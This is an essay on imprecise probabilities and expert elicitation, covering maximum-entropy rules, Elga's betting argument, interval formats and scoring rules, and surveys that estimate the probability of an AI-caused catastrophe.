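Objectivity is a reason to have some public rule, but it doesn't favour Williamson's in particular. If people may pick any value in the range, two analysts with the same evidence can report 0.001 and 0.25 and recommend opposite policies. A fixed rule prevents this, whether it is Williamson's, always reporting the midpoint, or always reporting the whole range.

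The argument from efficiency is that a single number is easier to store, combine and act on. An analyst with one probability needs to calculate only one expected value for each policy, far fewer calculations than maximality requires. This saves work, but it has no bearing on what the evidence supports.

The argument from caution is that extreme beliefs tend to lead to risky acts. A developer who is nearly certain that a system is safe will skip precautions, while one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.25 probably won't. The argument works for the running range but not for the earlier range of 0.6 to 0.95, where the rule selects 0.6. Someone acting on 0.6 would refuse a precaution that costs 0.7 of the loss it prevents, even though it is worth taking at most values in the range.

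Williamson also has to answer people who would rather keep the range. One alternative is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with several probabilities. If the same act comes out best each time, the analyst can choose it. In the precaution problem the best act varies, so the analyst still needs a way to choose. Williamson's rule provides one, but the analyst can use it and also report that the choice changes at a probability of 0.1.

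Another alternative is to hold beliefs about one's own probabilities. Williamson worries that this has no natural end, a problem he calls the uncertainty escalator. An expert who is unsure of her number gives a range, then becomes unsure of the ends of the range, and so on. In a 2014 paper he proposed ending this regress by tying a person's uncertainty to the propositions that her language can express. The worry shows that no report captures all of an expert's uncertainty, but not that she should stop at a single number, since she could also stop at the range.

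### The argument from worst-case loss

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, derive all three rules from the aim of keeping the worst expected loss as small as possible. The last step resembles Grünwald and Dawid's minimax theorem, but the choice of loss is different. They consider someone who does not yet know which decisions her beliefs will affect, and they propose four conditions for a default loss:

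- Fully believing a true proposition costs nothing.
- The loss rises as belief in a true proposition falls.
- The loss from a true proposition depends only on how strongly the person believes that proposition.
- Losses on unrelated subjects add up.

Only the logarithmic loss, or a multiple of it, meets all four conditions. The fourth condition is the main reason the loss must be logarithmic, because the probabilities of unrelated propositions multiply while their losses have to add, and the logarithm is the function that turns products into sums.

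That condition is doubtful for many policy decisions. Suppose either of two independent safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster. Wrongly trusting one may then do no harm, because the other still works, but wrongly trusting both may lead to the disaster. Landes and Williamson accept that a known loss should replace the default one. A government considering a ban on some kind of AI development has at least a rough idea of how large the loss from each outcome would be. In the earlier example, acting on 0.25 instead of those losses led to choosing the act with the higher worst expected loss.

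The default loss does not lead uniquely to Shannon entropy either. Landes and Williamson score beliefs about groups of outcomes as well as single outcomes, and the result depends on how much weight each grouping receives. In one of their examples, the least committal probability that two propositions are both true is 0.075 with Shannon entropy. It is 0.086 if every grouping counts equally, and 0.095 if only two-way divisions count. They favour Shannon entropy because its answer stays the same when someone adds an unrelated yes-or-no question to her language. Asking whether it will rain, for example, splits both catastrophe and no catastrophe in two, and the maximum-entropy value remains 0.25. (It fell to 0.20 in the previous section because the analyst divided only one of the two outcomes.)

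The argument assumes that a single number measures the strength of a belief, so it can't show that belief should be precise. Landes and Williamson acknowledge that advocates of imprecise probability reject this assumption, but say an advocate could still use their results to justify acting on one number. She would keep the whole set of probabilities as her belief and pick a high-entropy member of it only for making decisions. They call this formally equivalent to their own view, although conceptually different.

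### Learning something new

The difference between believing 0.25 and merely acting on it matters when new evidence arrives. Bayesians usually revise their beliefs by *conditionalisation*. When they learn that something is true, they discard the possibilities it rules out and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Teddy Seidenfeld argued that maximising entropy can conflict with conditionalisation.

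A die illustrates how conditionalisation and entropy maximisation can conflict. If someone knows only that the average roll is 3.5, entropy is highest when all six faces are equally likely. She then learns that the die has landed on an even number. Conditionalisation gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each, for an average of 4. If she instead maximises entropy again and keeps the average at 3.5, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. According to a result of Seidenfeld's that Landes and Williamson restate, the two methods agree if the new evidence is only that some proposition is true and the conditionalised beliefs still satisfy the old constraints. Here the second condition fails because the conditionalised average is 4. The obvious remedy is to drop the old constraint, since an average over all rolls need not hold for the even ones, but this requires someone to notice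 that the constraint no longer applies.

A similar problem affects expert ranges. Suppose an analyst has a range from 0.001 to 0.25, then sees a test result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If she has already replaced the range with its maximum-entropy value, 0.25, her probability rises to about 0.77. If she has kept the range, it becomes about 0.01 to 0.77, and its maximum-entropy value is 0.5 because the range now includes one half. Her answer therefore depends on whether she picks a single number before or after taking the test result into account. A precaution that costs 0.6 times the loss it would prevent is worth taking at 0.77 but not at 0.5.

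Williamson replies that his theory contains no earlier beliefs to revise. As Landes and Masterton explain, a person's total evidence at each moment determines what she should believe, with no fixed link to what she believed before. When maximising entropy conflicts with conditionalising, he prefers maximising entropy. This position is consistent, but it means that 0.25 was never a prior probability in the ordinary Bayesian sense. Anyone who receives that number without the range can only update it by conditionalising, which gives 0.77. It is therefore better to update the range before choosing a number.

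On the LessWrong forum, readers of Williamson's 2010 book debated a related case in *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism*, a post about the "MaxEnt puzzle". Someone is sure that Peterson is either a Swede or a Norwegian. She gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes, with 0.1 for the case where it is true and Peterson is a Swede and 0.1 for the case where it is true and he is a Norwegian. If she then learns that the hypothesis is true, conditionalisation gives a probability of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, that Peterson is a Swede. Maximising entropy gives 0.8, which Williamson considers clearly right.

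According to the post, the right answer is 0.5. The answer 0.8 makes sense if Peterson is a randomly chosen Scandinavian, but then the initial split should have been 0.16 and 0.04. An equal split suggests that whoever assigned it knew something else about Peterson, and maximising entropy discards that information. On Williamson's view, the initial numbers are not evidence and may have been arbitrary. Both sides have a point, because the example leaves out where the initial numbers came from. An AI expert who learns how often people have lost control of comparable technologies faces the same choice. If her earlier estimate rested on knowledge of the particular case, the new frequency should not simply replace it.

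### The centre of the range

The same post also calls it counter-intuitive that the rule so often selects an end of the range. For example, a follower of Williamson who is told only that a probability is at least 0.8 believes it is exactly 0.8.

Landes and Masterton develop an alternative that George Masterton had proposed, and illustrate the difference with coins. One of three machines made a coin. The chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 for machine A's coins, between 0.54 and 0.72 for machine B's, and between 0.68 and 0.84 for machine C's. Williamson's rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, as if machines B and C did not exist. Masterton's rule is to treat all the chances that remain possible as equally likely and take their average, the centre of mass of the set. This gives about 0.67. (The paper's figure is 0.658, because it takes the combined range of B and C to be 0.20 wide when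 it is 0.30.)

The centre of mass has a related weakness. If there are fifty machines of type C and only one of each other type, neither rule's result changes, although the coin almost certainly came from a type C machine. Landes and Masterton therefore recommend giving each machine equal weight first and then averaging within each machine's range, which gives 0.7525. For a panel, this would mean counting the experts or models behind each range.

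Masterton's rule also maximises entropy, but where Williamson's picks the least committal probability of catastrophe, Masterton's picks the least committal distribution over its possible chances. That distribution is even, with a mean of 0.1255 for the running range. Someone who follows Williamson's rule and then adds statements about chances to her language would arguably have to switch from 0.25 to 0.1255, although she has learned nothing. Masterton's rule avoids this problem, but adding one unrelated yes-or-no question changes its answer from 0.1255 to about 0.16. Landes and Masterton call the result a draw. They expect to use the centre of mass in most cases but admit that they have no conclusive argument for it.

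They also answer Williamson's worry about the escalator. They argue that if the evidence favours none of the possible chances, averaging evenly at any higher level of uncertainty gives the same centre of mass, so adding levels does no harm. The proof assumes that one can average evenly over all distributions on the range. This is a strong assumption, because those distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no standard even measure.

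Both rules are objective and maximise an entropy, yet they lead to opposite policies on a precaution that costs 0.2. So even someone who accepts that belief should be a single number has no agreed way to find that number.

### Known chances and ignorance

Didier Dubois and other critics of precise probability share Walley's objection that equal probabilities can't distinguish known chances from ignorance. A defender of precise probabilities can answer with distributions over chances, as Masterton does. Someone who knows her coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about her coin's bias may both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one toss lands heads, the first person stays at 0.5, while the second moves to two thirds if she had spread her belief evenly over the possible biases. Their beliefs differed before the toss, but the 0.5 alone doesn't show this. The objection therefore counts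 more against reporting one number than against having precise beliefs.

Chandler describes a problem with even distributions in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity X also seems to know nothing about 1/X, but an even distribution over one is uneven over the other. Suppose a project will take between one and two years. With an even distribution over the duration, the chance of finishing within 18 months is one half. With an even distribution over the speed, which lies between half a project and one project a year, the chance is two thirds. Using a set that contains every distribution avoids having to choose between the two.

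Choices can also depend on information that a single distribution leaves out. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg that Chandler retells, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow and black in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but prefer "yellow or black" to "red or black". No single distribution justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than yellow and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule justifies both because it favours the bets with known odds. A defender of precise belief can reply that these people are making a mistake, or that they dislike unknown odds. The example is therefore stronger evidence about how people choose than about what they should believe.

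In his 2010 defence of imprecise credence, James Joyce argues that assigning a precise probability often goes beyond what the evidence can support. Suppose a mint makes coins with unknown and unrelated biases, and someone gives each coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. If she tosses a hundred coins once each, she has to be about 96 per cent sure of getting between 40 and 60 heads. Nothing she knows about the mint justifies that confidence. She could avoid it by supposing that the biases may be linked, but to keep her probabilities precise, she would then have to say exactly how strongly. This is a good reason not to force a belief into one number, but it leaves open how someone with a range should act.

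### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that belief should be precise because people with imprecise beliefs cannot act sensibly. He imagined two bets on an event, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 if the event happens and gains 15 if it does not. The second swaps these outcomes, so anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain 5.

Suppose a person's range for the event is 0.2 to 0.8, she knows she will receive both offers, and her beliefs will not change between them. At a probability of 0.8, the first bet has an expected value of −5, so a permissive rule such as E-admissibility seems to let her refuse it. At 0.2, the second bet also has an expected value of −5, so she may refuse that too and gain nothing. A person with a precise probability would take at least one bet, because the first is worth taking below 0.6 and the second above 0.4. Elga considers it irrational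 to refuse both.

The running example's range, 0.001 to 0.25, causes the same problem with different stakes. Suppose one bet loses 80 in a catastrophe and gains 12 otherwise, while another gains 90 in a catastrophe and loses 8 otherwise. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, but together they gain at least 4 whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

Chandler replies that Elga has not shown that every rule for imprecise beliefs fails. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and correctly foresees her later choice will accept both of Elga's bets. If she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second, because its worst expected value is −5, and so she will gain nothing. If she accepts the first, she can then accept the second and be sure of gaining 5. Chandler proves that this rule always leads to accepting at least one bet, whatever the range, provided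 the person is also certain that she will remember her first choice, act rationally and keep the same beliefs. He shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit refusing both under these conditions, and leaves open whether the best-case rule can.

He also points out that Elga appeals only to intuition to support the claim that refusing both bets is irrational. The usual principle against choosing a worse option when a better one is available doesn't apply, because the person never faces a single choice between accepting both bets and refusing both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele likewise reply that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong.

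Those who favour the permissive rules can apply them to whole plans. Before the first offer, the plan of refusing both bets is worth 5 less than accepting both under every distribution in the set, so maximality excludes it. If the person has refused the first bet, she can still accept the second without going against any preference, since her rule permits either choice. She must remember the plan and stick to it, which is harder for a government whose members change between decisions. Elga's case is good evidence that acting on a range one decision at a time can waste a certain gain. It requires precise belief only if every acceptable way of acting on a range can waste that gain, and Chandler proves that at least one avoids this.

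### Best guesses and track records

DiGiovanni's case against always using a best guess also depends on separating belief from action. He defines a degree of belief as the weight a person gives to a possibility because of how plausible it seems. That weight is part of what she considers when deciding the odds at which she would bet. Someone who is made to name odds will always give a number, even if she had none in mind beforehand.

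A common defence of best guesses is that they lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni answers that "better" here usually means better in expectation, and that calculating an expectation requires a probability distribution. Assuming a single distribution can't settle whether a decision-maker should have one. A critic objects that the best guess still matters when the decision-maker must choose between only two options. But this shows only that the decision-maker must pick an option, which is possible without a single probability.

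A fallback is to weight every value in the range equally. DiGiovanni points out that the answer then depends on where in the model the equal weights are applied. In the earlier example of two independent failures, averaging the experts' final answers gave a higher risk than averaging their estimates for each failure.

DiGiovanni concedes that the limits of a range are vague, and critics add that even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow rests on assumptions nobody can fully justify. He replies that writing down exact limits for a vague opinion is arbitrary only as a description, whereas settling on one probability when the considerations don't determine it adds an opinion the person has no reason to hold. This distinction is persuasive when a person has weighed the considerations and found that they don't determine one number. It helps less in deciding how wide the range should be,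 and DiGiovanni accepts that people's intuitions about this may differ.

The best evidence for precise guesses is empirical. Gregory Lewis, who opposes using imprecise probabilities in forecasting, points out that skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for unclear geopolitical questions and do much better than chance, so their numbers must contain information that a very wide range would discard. DiGiovanni accepts this for the questions forecasters have been tested on but doubts that it holds for the far future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. A good record also supports only as much precision as the forecasters have demonstrated. Evidence that their second decimal place is informative is a reason to distinguish a 0.10 chance of catastrophe from a 0.15 chance, but it does not show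 that anyone can tell 0.001 from 0.004. That smaller difference can affect a decision, because a precaution that costs 0.002 of the loss it prevents is worth taking at 0.004 but not at 0.001.

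## Experiments on asking experts for ranges

When experts give a range such as 0.001 to 0.25, their answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Some methods produce bounds on a probability, and others produce quantiles of an uncertain quantity. Researchers have tested several methods on questions whose answers later became known, but nobody can run such a test on human extinction, so the results apply only partly to AI risk.

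### The main ways to ask

An interviewer can also use Walley's betting prices to question an expert. The interviewer offers her a ticket that pays out if an event happens, and raises the price until she no longer wants to buy. The interviewer then starts again from a high price and lowers it until she no longer wants to sell.

This method yields an imprecise probability in the strict sense, but a gap between the two prices can have other causes. A car dealer who knows exactly what a car is worth still buys below that price and sells above it to make a profit. Someone who dislikes gambling may quote a wide gap even for a coin she knows is fair. Including such a coin among the questions would show how much of an expert's gap comes from caution.

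Ecologists and public health researchers often use the *four-step format* instead. It asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those bounds. For example, an expert might think that a region has 150 to 300 native plant species, with a best guess of 200, and be 60 per cent confident in that interval. To compare her interval with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, analysts rescale them all to a common level, often 80 per cent. They multiply the distance from her best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives an 80 per cent interval of 133 to 333 species.

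These bounds are rough quantiles, and an expert with one precise distribution can supply them. The confidence question makes little sense when the quantity is the probability of a single event, because no observation can show whether the interval contains a true probability. In that case, analysts usually drop the question and keep the other three. The lowest and highest answers then resemble a lower and upper probability, and the best guess marks the value the expert favours. Rescaling such an interval can produce an impossible probability. If an expert gives a lowest value of 0.001, a highest of 0.25 and a best guess of 0.02, with 60 per cent confidence, her rescaled lower bound is −0.005.

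In the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a group of experts answers these questions. Each expert first studies the problem and answers alone. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ, but they don't have to agree. Each expert revises her answers in private, and the analyst combines them, usually by averaging the lowest values, the highest values and the best guesses separately.

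Averaging the experts' bounds gives a narrower range than a credal set that covers all their ranges. If one expert says 0.001 to 0.01 and another says 0.05 to 0.25, the averaged range is 0.0255 to 0.13, while the covering set runs from 0.001 to 0.25. Under the worst-case rule, a precaution that costs 0.2 times the loss it would prevent is worth taking with the covering set but not with the averaged range.

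The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving experts different weights. Each expert states the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of quantities, including test quantities whose true values the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below her 5th percentile, 45 per cent between her 5th and 50th, 45 per cent between her 50th and 95th, and 5 per cent above her 95th. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by another for how informative (roughly, how narrow) her distributions are. The analyst then drops experts with very poor calibration and averages the remaining experts' distributions, using the products as weights.

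The weights can differ greatly. Suppose an expert answers 20 test questions, and two of the true answers fall below her intervals and two above, with the rest split evenly around her middle figures. Her calibration score is about 0.62. If four fall below and four above, her score is about 0.006, which makes her weight about a hundred times smaller before the analyst allows for informativeness.

| Method | What the expert states | What it yields |
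|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | highest buying price, lowest selling price | an imprecise probability |
| Four-step format | lowest, highest, best guess, confidence | rough quantiles of a quantity |
| Three steps, for one event | lowest, highest, best guess | bounds on a probability, with a favourite value |
| IDEA | the same answers, before and after discussion | averaged quantiles or averaged bounds, depending on the question |
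| Cooke's method | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | one weighted distribution |

### How often intervals contain the truth

People usually make their intervals too narrow. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step format in three studies. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80 per cent intervals contained the right answer 68.1 per cent of the time, an average shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

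This was a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those used different participants and questions. Two of the three studies give a more direct comparison, between the four-step format and a three-point procedure that lacks the confidence question. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

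*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews other evidence that the form of the question affects people's intervals. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80 per cent interval than when they gave its two ends as separate 90 per cent bounds. Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 90 per cent intervals were too narrow, their 70 per cent intervals were about right, and their 50 per cent intervals were too wide.

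In several protocols, experts give the bounds before their best guess, on the theory that thinking about extremes brings more evidence to mind. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 people, who gave their best guess either first or last. One question was what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Others were about the participants themselves, such as how many had petted a cat in the past three days, so nobody could look up the answer. The order had no significant effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests, and it did not affect the calibration of the intervals.

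Group methods have a better record, partly because averaging several people's answers cancels some of their individual errors. In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested one such method, IDEA, by asking 76 participants in eight groups about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion and revision improved them further.

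The main evidence for Cooke's weighting is a 2017 review by Abigail Colson and Cooke of 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80 per cent of each study's test questions and checked the results on the rest. On a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off may be good for estimating a typical value, but it is less attractive when the decision depends on a small chance of disaster.

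The method also requires that performance on the test questions predict performance on the real question. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the third of forecasters most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on short-run questions were similar, so weighting forecasters by their performance on those questions would do little to show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

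A range for the probability of a single event can't be scored by hit rate. A range from 0.001 to 0.25, for example, is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening. If an expert gave that range to each of a hundred unrelated events and 60 of them happened, the result would discredit the range, but experts on AI catastrophe have no such collection of cases.

### The wording of an extinction question

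The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5 per cent for extinction from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on short-run questions.

The institute then asked the same people again, using a different form of question. It showed them the probabilities of ten events, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

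The institute switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, though people often attribute this effect to the switch alone. The examples clearly mattered, because when the institute removed the lowest ones in a follow-up described by 80,000 Hours, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says that they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low.

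Percentages can distort answers in the opposite direction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100 per cent. One reason is that an answer near the end of a scale has more room for error towards the middle. If a group's considered opinion is 0.1 per cent, but half its members answer 0 per cent and half answer 1 per cent, the average is 0.5 per cent, which is five times the group's considered opinion. Words such as "low" are no more reliable than percentages. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

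The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. During the interview, Karger asks the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely someone in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guesses less than 1 in a million, then raises her guess to 1 in 70,000 after he tells her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. He puts the right answer at around 1 in 50,000, so the example made her estimate more accurate. Researchers can repeat the exercise with many rare events whose frequencies they know, and the institute had begun a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers than others.

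At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second form of question on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less than the public's, since many of them already had a considered estimate, but even a shift by a factor of 100 would change many decisions. A precaution that costs 0.001 of the loss it prevents is worth taking at a risk of 2 per cent but not at 0.02 per cent. Asking each expert in both formats and publishing both answers would also help to show whether a range reflects an unsettled opinion or a clumsy interview.

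### What precise answers are worth

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce a large test of how much accuracy forecasters lose when they express probabilities coarsely.

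The published version (2018) covers 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the probability scale into equal categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. They then measured how much this rounding increased the Brier score.

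| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

These are average increases in error, and a few questions with very large increases raised them. The medians for superforecasters are much smaller, at 10.2, 54.7 and 141.7 per cent. Good forecasters often give probabilities close to zero, where rounding can increase the error by a large proportion. With seven categories, a forecast of 1 per cent becomes about 7 per cent. If the event does not happen, the penalty rises about fiftyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0051, although both penalties are small.

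The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Education and mathematical skill did not predict this ability once the researchers controlled for forecasting accuracy, but an hour of training in probability and working in a team did. The researchers assigned volunteers to training and teams at random, so both probably improved the ability. An organisation that wants more informative numbers from its experts can therefore train them in probability or have them work in teams.

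The benefits of precision are less clear for the small probabilities in most AI estimates. For forecasts between 0 and 14 per cent, rounding increased the average error of all forecasters by 3.4 per cent but reduced the median error by 0.5 per cent. With a logarithmic score, rounding improved both the average and median scores. Superforecasters still lost a lot of accuracy from rounding in this range, so some people's small probabilities are informative even if a typical volunteer's are not.

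The study can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01, because the researchers replaced forecasts of zero with 1 per cent to avoid infinite penalties in the logarithmic test. Volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results also do not cover questions that take decades to settle.

Another limitation is that the test compared single numbers with fixed categories, not with ranges that experts chose to express their uncertainty. The researchers also assumed that a reader would take the midpoint of each category. An expert who reports 0.02 to 0.06 gives more information than one who can only choose the category from 0 to 0.14. The results are good evidence against coarse vocabularies such as "low confidence" and "high confidence", but they don't show that a carefully chosen range is less useful than a single number.

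### How readers react to ranges and to disagreement

An analyst can say that two experts both put a risk between 0.001 and 0.25, or that one says 0.001 and the other says 0.25. Both statements produce the same credal set, but in three studies published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred vague sources that agreed over equally informative sources that conflicted. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

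When Smithson's participants faced a possible loss, however, they were almost evenly split between preferring vague agreement and preferring open disagreement, although they still trusted conflicting sources less. The general preference for vague agreement may therefore have little effect on choices about a catastrophe, even if open disagreement damages the experts' reputation.

Laure Cabantous and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern among US insurers in 2011. The insurers charged higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when they knew it. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less. An analyst who turns a panel's disagreement into one range may therefore change how people act, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

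David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that readers of climate reports often interpreted terms such as "very likely" in ways that fell well outside the official definitions. Their interpretations were closer to those definitions when the numerical range appeared next to the words. An AI report that calls a risk "low" could also put the numerical range next to the word.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information than those who read them in words. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if their estimates were poor.

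### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

It is relatively easy to reward an expert for reporting a quantile truthfully. Suppose she names a figure for some quantity, then loses 9 dollars for each unit by which the outcome exceeds it, or 1 dollar for each unit by which the outcome falls short. Her best answer is her 90th percentile. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, show that several predictions with linear incentives can partly reveal an expert's distribution. They also show how to recover all of it using *binarized* scoring, in which a better score gives her a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, so her attitude to risk does not distort her answer. Both methods assume that she has a single distribution to reveal.

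An expert with a probability range may do better by reporting a single number, even when the interviewer asks for separate buying and selling prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1,000 dollars if the event happens, and the interviewer draws a price at random between 0 and 1,000 dollars. The expert buys the ticket if the price is below her stated buying price, sells it if the price is above her stated selling price, and otherwise does nothing. If her range is 0.001 to 0.25 and she honestly states a buying price of 1 dollar and a selling price of 250 dollars, her worst expected gain is about 281 dollars. If she states 250 dollars for both, it is about 312 dollars. Under the worst-case rule, she should therefore report a probability of exactly 0.25. Honest prices are best only if she applies the rule to each possible trade separately.

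No adjustment to the payments removes the difficulty completely. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 0.1255 receives a penalty of 0.016 if the event does not happen and 0.765 if it does. Suppose the scoring rule also accepts the range from 0.001 to 0.25. If the range's penalties are lower in both cases, someone who firmly believes 0.1255 gains by pretending to be imprecise. If they are the same or higher in both cases, someone with the range loses nothing by reporting 0.1255. If the range's penalty is lower in one case and higher in the other, some single number still has penalties at least as low as the range's in both cases, as long as the rule gives precise forecasters no reason to lie.

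Fröhlich and Williamson cite theorems by Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) and Schoenfield (2017) that rule out scores for which an honest range is strictly better than every other report. In their 2024 paper, Fröhlich and Williamson respond by tying the score to a decision. A decision maker applies the worst-case rule to the forecaster's set, and the forecaster's score is the loss from the act chosen. To judge long-run performance, they take the highest expected score over the set of distributions that generate the data.

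Under this scheme, reporting the correct set never scores worse than reporting anything else. It may only tie, because for any one decision problem, a single number can replace some sets without loss. But for every set with different upper or lower expectations from the correct one, there is some decision problem in which the correct set scores better.

The ban from the section on theorems shows why a forecaster who does not know the decision in advance may need to report the whole range. Without lotteries, the worst-case choice for the range from 0.001 to 0.25 is not to ban. A single number leads to the same choice only if it is below about 0.231. Suppose another user of the forecast is considering a precaution that costs 0.24 of the loss it prevents. For the same range, the worst-case choice is to take the precaution, and a single number leads to that choice only if it is above 0.24. No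 single number leads both users to these choices, but the range does.

Fröhlich and Williamson also ask whether users can trust the expected loss that a forecast implies. They picture the forecaster as an insurer who charges a premium equal to that loss and covers whatever the user actually loses. A forecast of 0.1255 leads the government to the right decision about the ban but can still understate the risk, because the implied premium is 0.1255 and the expected loss could be as high as 0.25. With the full range, the premium is 0.25, which is enough to cover that expected loss.

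Singh, Chau and Muandet proposed another solution in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). The decision maker first tells the forecaster how she will reduce a set to a single forecast, choosing at random between several methods. In a simple version, she tosses a coin to decide whether to use the lower or the upper end of the reported range, and the forecaster receives an ordinary Brier score for that end. A forecaster who reduces her own range the same way when working out her expected score does best by reporting both ends honestly.

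This avoids the impossibility theorems by making the score random and by giving the forecaster a way to resolve her indecision. The second part is a strong assumption. A forecaster with the range 0.001 to 0.25 who kept to the worst-case rule would report 0.25 for both ends, just as she would when stating betting prices. Both proposals also need outcomes to score, and an expert who expects to be paid only if humanity survives has no financial reason to report a high risk of extinction.

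## Surveys: how far estimates of AI risk spread

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the probability that AI will directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning that more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer for the period to 2100 as 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent with neither assumption.

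The institute surveys this panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and researchers at policy institutes, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The superforecasters' medians are less than half the experts', according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Insider.gr.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
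|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is 12.5. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

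Some of the uncertainty behind the 5 per cent estimate should therefore clear up by 2030, when people will know how fast AI has progressed. A precaution that costs one-twentieth of the loss it prevents is worth taking if the risk is 10 per cent but not if it is 2 per cent. A government may do better to wait if it can still take the precaution in 2030 and the risk before then is as small as the panel thinks.

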